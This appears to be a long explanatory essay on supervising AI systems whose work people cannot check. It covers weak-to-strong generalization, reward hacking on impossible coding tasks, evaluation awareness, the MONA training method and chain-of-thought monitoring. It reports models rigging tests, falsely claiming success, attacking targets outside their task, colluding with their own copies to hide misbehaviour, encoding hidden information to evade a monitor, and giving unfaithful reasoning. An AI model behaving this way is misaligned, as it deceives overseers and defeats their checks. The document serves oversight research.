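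They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it often did wrongly. Then they trained the strong model on those faulty labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

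If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes exactly would recover none of it.

The strong students consistently beat their supervisors. GPT-4 did especially well when the researchers changed its training to let it keep its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. Trained this way with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on standard language tasks. It recovered far less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

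Burns and colleagues warned that the comparison might be too favourable. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. GPT-4's training data also already included a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, and nobody can supply equivalent data for tasks that are beyond people.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) kept the training answers correct and varied the difficulty of the questions, from third-grade science to college-level subjects. Models trained on easy questions did well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions.

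Later work was less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. They found that transfer between difficulty levels was often limited, and that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the whole range. By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research. Bowkis and colleagues cite work in which agents try to raise PGR, and they worry about a later stage in which agents also invent the measures. A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

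These experiments are mostly about ability. GPT-4 had no reason to do worse on questions whose answers the researchers were withholding, so its results are little evidence of whether motives carry over. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Two models can thus learn to give the same kind of answer on one task and behave very differently on others, depending on the apparent reason for the answer. An overseer who checks only the answers on the first task could miss the difference.

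Carlsmith suggests using transfer between checkable tasks as evidence about uncheckable ones. Suppose people can check physics problems of difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some reason to expect it would also do well on level 3. He adds that this doesn't work on scheming models. It has the same weakness with a model that aims for approval. Both would do well on level 2 because people can check their answers. Their behaviour would change on level 3, where people can't check, and the experiment doesn't test that level.

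Carlsmith adds that training on tasks with clear scores may eventually produce general abilities that carry over to everything else, but possibly only in much more powerful models, which would pose a greater risk of scheming.

### When the task is impossible

Some of the clearest evidence that models behave differently under pressure comes from coding tasks that are impossible to complete without cheating. A well-behaved model reports that it cannot do the task, but a model can also rig the tests meant to check its work. This is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward in training but that the designer would not want.

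Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks by default, according to figures Bowkis and colleagues take from its system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 45.0% to 37.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, and from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

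Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's system card for the model, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. This was the only one of Apollo's tests for covert action in which GPT-5.5 did anything deceptive.

These percentages depend heavily on what the testers count. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered GPT-5's measured deception rate on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. The 45% for Opus 4.7 and the 29% for GPT-5.5 are not comparable, because Anthropic counted attempts to cheat and Apollo Research counted false claims of success.

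Bowkis and colleagues read such results as a sign that bad behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The evidence for a steady trend is thin, because impossible tasks are an extreme case and we can infer little from them about tasks of intermediate difficulty. But they should still worry an overseer, because a question whose answer people cannot check may also be too hard for the model. The model can then report that it failed or produce something that looks like an answer. Somebody notices the fake in a coding test, but perhaps nobody would in a report on the safety of a new model.

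Newer results suggest that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment using some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". As bait, OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model was not allowed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had not built training exercises to match this test, but it had penalised cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that good behaviour carried over.

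The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a different result from a similar experiment. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

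Both experiments test whether a model that is stuck on a hard problem will attack something outside its assignment. Astra's perfect score on the bait test did not carry over to the other exercise, even though the two experiments are far more like each other than like writing a safety report. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in its test is limited evidence about other tasks. But Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the institute's exercises were simulations, and the institute did not yet know whether this had affected Astra's actions.

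### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, for remarks to that effect. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The rate for GPT-5.5 at high effort was 27.7%.

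Astra behaved well in Apollo's tests. In one of them, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Even so, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because rates of evaluation awareness were high and testing lasted only three days.

Evaluation awareness has not risen steadily from model to model, and the measurements are hard to compare. OpenAI gave a rate of 22.1% for GPT-5.5 in that model's system card and 27.7% in Astra's. Forkast reported 43% for one version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lower rate is not necessarily good news, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, OpenAI cautioned against taking comfort from the lower figure for Sol.

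An overseer needs to see how a model behaves when it has something to gain from misbehaving, but the model may recognize the test from an obvious temptation. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to deliberately score below 50%. It scored 99.6%, but it voiced awareness of being tested in 52% of the samples, compared with none in a version without the incentive. Its high score may therefore not show how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

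A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. To check for such a difference, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with AI-simulated tools in place of the real ones. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This counts against the idea that Astra behaves better only when it recognises a test, though OpenAI could not exclude tasks on which a model recognised the test without saying so.

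METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, anticipated this kind of result when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported far fewer such tendencies in Astra. Either better motives or better concealment would explain the improvement. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish between them, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

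### Tests closer to the true task

If nobody can score the true task, researchers can look for proxies that resemble it more closely than most. Bowkis and colleagues propose questions that an expert can answer but the overseer cannot. For example, someone untrained in chemistry could judge a chemical argument with an AI's help, and a chemist could then grade her verdict. Such experiments can show whether a method of oversight helps people judge work beyond their own ability, and how often they accept a persuasive wrong answer. But chemists have had a long time to correct their field's mistakes, and much of what they know is probably in the model's training data. A method that works under those conditions might fail on questions that no expert can answer.

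Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that people finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Testers would give the model the notes and code from partway through a project and compare its next steps with what the researchers went on to find. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more finished research to test them on. Testers could train copies of an older model on different proxy tasks and see which training best prepared them for the real projects. This would give direct evidence about which proxies work, but only for a weaker model and for projects that people completed without it.

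Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes using unpublished research as a similar test for questions that experiments cannot settle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have unpublished work that may resemble the hardest tasks to check. Testers could see whether a model reproduces the findings or improves on them. However, the human researchers may have been wrong, so agreeing with them does not show that a model is right, and a model that disagrees might have understood the question better. Greenblatt acknowledges that closeness to a human answer is a flawed proxy, and that training a model towards it for long enough could make its behaviour worse.

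His most ambitious proposal is to measure how a model's alignment changes as tasks become harder to check, while varying the quality of the oversight it had in training. For example, researchers could train three copies of a model on research questions, giving reviewers ten minutes per answer for the first copy, an hour for the second, and a day for the third. A panel that spends a week on each answer would then grade all three copies.

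If the panel finds hardly any misleading answers from any copy, their behaviour seems to depend little on how closely people were checking. If it finds them in 20%, 10% and 5% of cases, the copies have learned to satisfy the reviewers they had. In that case, a model trained with the company's best reviewers has probably done the same, and may be misleading them in ways they cannot see. Researchers could repeat the experiment with harder questions and longer projects to extend the trend towards tasks that nobody can check.

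The chart addresses the worry about a model that aims for approval, which ordinary proxy tasks do not address. It recreates the situation of an overseer who cannot find the truth, but at a level where people can find it. The chart still relies on extrapolation, and Greenblatt doubts that the results would be as clean as a graph suggests. Project length worries him less, because AI systems work so fast that a test could run for a fifth of the time they would later have on their own, and researchers would need to extrapolate only fivefold. Grading the result is harder, because a project that would take people years could also take them many months or years to check. This limits how far the measured part of the chart can extend.

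Greenblatt assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently when they detect a test. Without that assumption, the most reassuring chart is ambiguous, because a model that inferred what the best possible human test could detect, and behaved well up to that point, would satisfy the week-long panel however little time reviewers had during training. To catch such a model, Greenblatt suggests trying to read its internal reasoning. Another option is to mislead it about its situation, if necessary with an entire fake world, and see whether its behaviour changes.

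## Supervising the steps instead of the result

Reviewers who cannot tell whether a model's safety report is right may still be able to tell whether the model worked sensibly. They can look at which tests it ran, how it dealt with a surprising result and whether each inference follows from the evidence. Process-based supervision means rewarding or approving a system's steps on this basis, before anyone knows their results, whereas outcome-based supervision means rewarding the final result, whatever steps produced it.

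In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising process. They observed that people already trust a lot of work because of the process behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists trust their dates for the earliest stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment, even though no written record will ever confirm those dates.

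Outcome-based training needs outcomes, which for many important tasks arrive very late or never. A company can learn within half an hour whether a video kept somebody watching, but to train a model the same way to predict a vaccine's effects over 30 years, it would have to wait 30 years for the first scores. Stuhlmüller and Byun saw the same difficulty in policy, institutional planning and alignment research. They proposed dividing such work into short pieces that a person can judge separately. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her can check whether each study was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled her and whether it had glaring flaws. She then discards the studies that fail and combines the rest. A supervisor can correct any of these steps without knowing whether the supplements would help.

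Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought that process-based systems would be safer. If a company trains an AI business adviser on reported profits, the adviser will learn to do whatever raises them, which may include tampering with the accounts. If the company instead trains it on a supervisor's opinion of each decision before the decision is carried out, the adviser gains nothing by tampering with the accounts, because the supervisor will not consult them.

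The argument is more convincing for telescopes than for safety reports. Engineers understand mirrors and motors because they have watched many of them work and fail, and researchers prefer randomised trials because other kinds of study have misled them. Both groups learned from outcomes which steps to trust. Long-range forecasters can learn some of this from short-range forecasts that have been scored. But too few safety assessments of highly capable models have been shown to be right or wrong for anyone to know which of their steps to trust.

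Ought also expected strong pressure toward supervising results. Once a developer has a number that measures the final result, she can nearly always raise it by adjusting all of a system's parts together, and afterwards the parts no longer make sense separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system might include a component that rejects such changes. A reader objected that the people maintaining the system would have little reason to keep that component while under pressure to improve the number.

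### Rewarding each step

Some early work on process-based supervision dealt with mathematics. Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model should get feedback on each step of a solution, and Lightman and colleagues studied the idea further in 2023. Outcome-based training fully rewards a model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, whereas feedback on each step penalizes both mistakes.

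However, grading the steps does not stop a system from aiming at the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, normally maximises the total reward over a whole task. A step that gets a slightly worse grade is still worth taking if it makes later steps score much better. The system therefore learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final score, but some of its steps may be bad in ways the grader misses.

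David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in June 2025 that "process supervision" had changed its meaning. He said that people who used the term for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, typically meant rewarding individual steps while still maximising the sum of those rewards. Developers often gave these models a reward only at the end, he said. Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is, because companies keep their training methods to themselves. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, withheld details of their own procedure as proprietary. But Lindner's description fits the pressure that Stuhlmüller and Byun predicted three years earlier.

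### How MONA works

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a way of training an agent so that it doesn't learn to prepare reward hacks several steps in advance, even hacks nobody would have noticed.

Suppose an agent works through a task in steps and receives a reward r_t at step t. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

r_t + E[γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T],

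where E stands for the expected value, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because later rewards count at all, the agent can learn to take a step that earns nothing now but pays off in the end. Such training gets most of its power from this. It also makes possible what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

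MONA trains the agent to maximise only

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is the overseer's approval. This is her estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task, and she makes it without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer could see in advance that they were worthwhile.

The overseer can put a lot of effort into her estimate because she makes it during training, not while the agent is working for a customer. She could ask the agent to explain itself, or commission a research project on the likely consequences of a single action, but she must not wait to see how the action turns out.

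*MONA*, the blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, bases the method on two assumptions. One is that people can judge a single action more easily than a long sequence of actions. The other is that a reward hack that fits into one step usually does less harm than one that takes many.

An agent trained this way can become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the future reward that a human expert would expect to collect if she took over immediately afterwards. At every step the agent then picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which does this perfectly earns, on average, at least as much reward as the expert would alone, and that it acts optimally if the expert does.

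### What the agent has an incentive to influence

The paper's main theorem is about which things an agent could benefit from influencing. It uses a causal diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over X if a path of arrows runs from its action through X to something its training rewards.

Under ordinary training, the action a_t affects the current state of the world s_t, which affects the next state, and so on:

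a_t → s_t → s_(t+1) → … → s_j → r_j.

Such a path leads to every later reward r_j, and all of those rewards count. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward, including by tampering with whatever measures them.

Under MONA, an action can affect the reward it receives through only two paths, a_t → s_t → r_t and a_t → s_t → A_t. The action still affects the future, but nothing that happens later counts towards its reward. So the agent has a control incentive over only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

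The approval is still on that list, so an agent gains by making the overseer think an action is good, whether or not it is. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might acquire aims that its training did not directly encourage and pursue a long-term hack because of them. A scheming model could do this no matter how short-sighted its training was.

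### The test-writing experiment

In the first of three experiments, the overseer needed an AI's help to measure that AI's own work. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in words and had to write ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests and was instructed to check that they were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

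The agent can cheat easily. If the problem is to count something in a list, it can write tests in which the list is empty and the answer is zero, and then a program that always returns zero. The tests are correct and the program passes them, but it doesn't solve the problem.

The grade for the tests carried a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. As an invented example, suppose thorough tests get a grade of 0.9 and lead to a program that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and lead to a program that passes them all. Ordinary training adds the weighted grade to the program's reward, so the trivial tests get a higher reward (0.08 + 1 = 1.08) than the thorough ones (0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69). When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it counts only the weighted grade, so the thorough tests get the higher reward (0.09 compared with 0.08).

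The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems, using the same reward function for both. They then scored the agents' programs on better tests that the agents had never seen. The agents from ordinary training had collected more reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on these hidden tests because they had learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them. Agents in both groups had tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

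Filan objected that trivial tests are correct, so a grader who checks only correctness should rate them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner agreed that MONA would not discourage trivial tests in that case, but he thought the model would mostly write sensible tests anyway, out of habit, and that the grader probably had a slight preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The team had not run the experiment with a grader that checked correctness alone. Lindner defended the set-up as realistic, since a human reviewer would also find it odd to see the same empty list ten times.

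Lindner's answer limits what the experiment shows. MONA removed the reward for preparing the hack, and that conclusion is fairly secure because both groups were graded identically. But the good tests came from the model's existing habits and the grader's preferences. MONA will not protect an overseer who likes the first step of a hack at least as much as the first step of honest work.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

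The second experiment studied an agent that gets round a monitor. The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an invented loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

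Agents from ordinary training scored well above that limit, while the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agents' decisions changed with it. The agents had learned to hint at nationality through tone. One described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably. When the researchers made her English but kept her income and expenses the same, it wrote that her "extremely low margin needs careful consideration". MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their decisions.

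Reading an AI's work may not be enough to supervise it. Every rewritten application passed a monitor that checked only for mentions of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers not to combine such a monitor with ordinary training over a whole task unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning.

The third experiment is a computer game that allows many more steps. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every other step. The designers want it to push in just one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box fall, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so an agent that cheats slowly still earns about 1.5, while an honest agent earns less than 1. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore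 cheat if it can find out how.

The researchers based the approval on a policy that plays as intended, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon lengthened, it eventually began to block the camera, first from positions where cheating took few steps and later from all positions. Random errors in the approval made an agent with a very short horizon incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for this. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps still gave good behaviour despite the errors, which he had expected to do more damage.

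To find such a range, a developer would need to know how many steps the cheat takes. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took several boxes, longer horizons became safe. They note that in practice nobody will know how complicated the cheat is, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

### Heath's reproduction

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera game. He confirmed the original contrast using data the first team had released, without retraining the two original methods. He then replaced the ideal approval, which came from a policy known to play correctly, with approval from a program trained on examples. The program separately estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended play and the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the first minus the second.

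| Training method | Blocks the camera and cheats | Plays as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated but also failed to do the task about 88% of the time. Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. He points out that an agent has no opportunity to cheat if it fails at everything, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

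The 99.9% figure is also less relevant to an overseer than it looks, because the researchers needed a policy that already solved the task in the right way to get ideal approval. An overseer who had such a policy for writing safety reports would not need the AI's report.

### Single steps that look good

MONA does not prevent a bad action that earns approval immediately. A chatbot, for example, can flatter its user in a single reply. In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote a program that listed each expected input with its answer, which passes every test without solving the problem. The researchers had to notice this before they could remove the incentive for it by penalising long programs.

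They could notice the cheat because it was visible in the code. One step in a safety report might be the claim that a worrying test result came from a fault in the testing software. If the claim is convincing and the reviewers can't examine the fault, MONA will reward it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain an action before the overseer judges it, and they admit that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

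The overseer can reduce the danger by choosing smaller steps. Lindner's rule is to use the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. In his example, the overseer lets a research agent work for an hour and then judges whether its approach is good, instead of waiting a day and judging the result. Steps can also be too small. A reviewer who approves an analysis one line of code at a time may find nothing wrong with any line and never ask whether the analysis answers the question.

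### Approval that depends on outcomes

Showing the overseer what an action leads to may improve her estimates, but it can also let the final result back into the reward through her approval. The researchers tried a version of this on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, and used the result of that decision as the approval. Although training was still short-sighted, the agent soon learned to put hints about nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because those hints affected the frozen copy's decisions.

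Approval can depend on outcomes to any degree. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer asks whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself. In a less restrictive version, which they expect will often be best, she predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, she lets the whole task run and passes back the final score, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting the overseer see only the immediate outcome may be harmless. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended showing the overseer of an agent using a computer the immediate effect of each action, mainly to avoid silly mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

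Outside help can cause the same problem. If the overseer sets up a prediction market on how well each loan decision will score, some traders may notice the hints about nationality and bet on a high score. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it was going to do well.

According to Filan, MONA fails when the overseer foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. If she doesn't foresee the reward, she has no reason to approve the first step of a hack, and if she foresees both the reward and the method, she will refuse. He gave the example of an AI that proposes to set up a company, where the overseer can tell that the company will meet its targets but not how. Lindner thought this was unlikely to happen to people who worked through the consequences themselves, though he accepted that it could happen with prediction markets.

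In a company with a product to launch, it may be more common than he suggests. Reviewers there know which conclusion their employer would like, and can often tell which way of analysing the data will lead to it. If they approve a step partly because it helps lead to that conclusion, they are rewarding the outcome again.

### Move 37

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer would not approve. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to many experts, who only later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer could have predicted how good it was.

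Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a good example. When Lee returned to the table and saw AlphaGo's move, he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some point in it. So a top player might have rated the move highly enough for an agent to learn it. Filan thinks some of the opening moves computers have discovered are better examples. They look bad to people at first but often make sense about ten moves later, in a game that lasts around 200.

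The disagreement is about how much better people are at recognising a good action than at thinking of one. Lindner finds it far easier to judge research proposals than to come up with them, and he expects that an agent trained on his judgements could become a much better researcher than he is. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Go suits this test because its rules determine the true score.

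Go is an unusual case because winning is exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, so giving up move 37 would have been a pure loss. If the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strategy they don't understand may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure. An overseer who can't tell which has a good reason to give up both. A company that does so may be at a serious disadvantage to competitors that don't. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

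### Sound steps and a wrong conclusion

Even if an overseer judges every step fairly, the result may be wrong. Suppose a safety report estimates the chance of a serious accident in ten stages, and at each stage the model makes a choice that lowers the estimate by a fifth compared with the best available figure. It might leave out an odd test result or assume that users are a little more careful than they are. A reviewer could find each choice defensible. Together, the choices multiply the estimate by 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the report understates the risk by a factor of about nine.

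MONA deals with one possible cause of this. If approval doesn't depend on the report's conclusion, training gives the model no reason to lean towards a particular one. But the reviewers may slightly prefer reassuring choices themselves, or the model may have learned to prefer them from its training data. In either case the errors all lean the same way, and someone has to compare the ten choices side by side to see it, because judging each step separately doesn't reveal the pattern.

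Farquhar and colleagues accept that there are no guarantees, since the path to a reward hack beyond anyone's control might also be the one that seems best to people at each step. The paper's appendix gives a small example of how unreliable short-sightedness can be as a guide. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, totalling 91, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100, totalling −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the good path, one that looks two steps ahead takes the bad path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the good path again. The most short-sighted agent is right by luck, and it could also begin a hack by accident because the first move happened to look good. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than having an agent search for hacks, since outcomes that look good but are bad should be hard to reach by chance.

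### When the overseer cannot judge a step either

When people can't check a report as a whole, they may not be able to check some of its steps either. For example, a model might claim that a pattern in its successor's internal activity shows that the successor is honest, and nobody at the company may be able to tell whether it does.

Even with bad approval, MONA still has some effect, because it never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent therefore has no training incentive to prepare a hack that earns reward later. In the camera game, agents with no approval at all avoided cheating better than agents with very noisy approval. But the agents without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because they had no other guide to which steps were useful.

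The mildest failure is therefore an agent that does nothing useful, as in Heath's experiment. A worse failure is likely when the overseer's mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors partly cancel out, which is why the camera game still worked with so many of them. But a reviewer who cannot follow an argument will tend to judge it by its confident tone, familiar methods or length, which mislead her in the same direction every time. An agent that learns from her approval will learn to produce arguments with these features.

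She could instead refuse to approve what she cannot follow. In the discussion of the Farquhar and colleagues post, a contributor to the project suggested telling human raters to mark down any leap they don't understand, even a correct one, and to prefer several small steps that reach the same conclusion. This limits the agent to reasoning that people can follow, so it loses any insight that doesn't break into small steps. Rating also becomes harder as the work gets longer, because the rater has to remember what came before. He proposed having AI systems debate the merits of each step in front of the rater, which means relying on those systems as well.

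A company deciding whether to deploy a new model could use the same principle without retraining anything. Before running any tests, its current model could write down which tests it will use and which results would count against deployment. Reviewers would approve or reject this plan before anyone knew the results, much as scientists register a study in advance. Fixing the plan early makes it harder to choose methods for the answer they give, but Heath cautions that an overseer who rewards only compliance with such plans may be too restrictive for the work to produce anything new. The plan also doesn't help reviewers check the claim about internal activity. If the conclusion depends on that claim, it remains unsupported even when they approve every other step, though they know which claim they would be taking on trust.

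## Whether the reasoning a model shows is the reasoning it used

Reviewers often rely on a model's chain of thought to judge how it did its work. If a model drafting a safety report wrote that one bad test result might delay the launch and was best left out, reviewers would see that it was omitting the result on purpose.

A reasoning model's chain of thought can be more candid than its answer. Training rewards answers that look good to whoever scores them, but in the simplest case nobody scores the chain of thought, which affects the reward only by helping the model reach a better answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the chain of thought may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

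A less capable model can monitor a stronger one by reading its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, during coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can catch reward hacking far better than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same advantage in almost every setting the company studied. The researchers in these experiments had other ways to find out whether the model had cheated, but an overseer who cannot check a model's report has to decide how far to trust its chain of thought.

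### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a person or an AI system reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. A model's chain of thought can therefore be monitorable for one kind of behaviour and not for another. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but hardly monitorable in one test of whether they were telling users what those users wanted to hear.

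Each property can hold without the other two. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. The description is easy to follow, but it does not reflect how the model found the answer, and a monitor could not use it to work out how the model did so.

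Suppose a model reasons in a private shorthand in which every symbol stands for a step it actually takes. Its chain of thought would be faithful, but neither a person nor a monitor could read it. Another model might write mostly gibberish, with a few made-up reasons for its actions, but always name the scoring file when it is about to tamper with it. A monitor that searches for that name would catch every attempt, even though the text is neither legible nor faithful.

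METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers may not need complete faithfulness to monitor models. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks, rather than as an account of its thinking. This is reasonable for an overseer who wants to catch sabotage, but an overseer who hopes to judge a safety report by its reasoning needs more, because even a monitor that detects every act of sabotage may not show why the model reached its conclusion.

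### The hint experiments

Researchers have no independent record of a model's real reasoning to compare with its chain of thought, but they can plant something that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions, asking each one with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in metadata and one that the user seemed to favour.

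*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an overseer should not take a long explanation as a sign that it is faithful. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

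Young repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of them.

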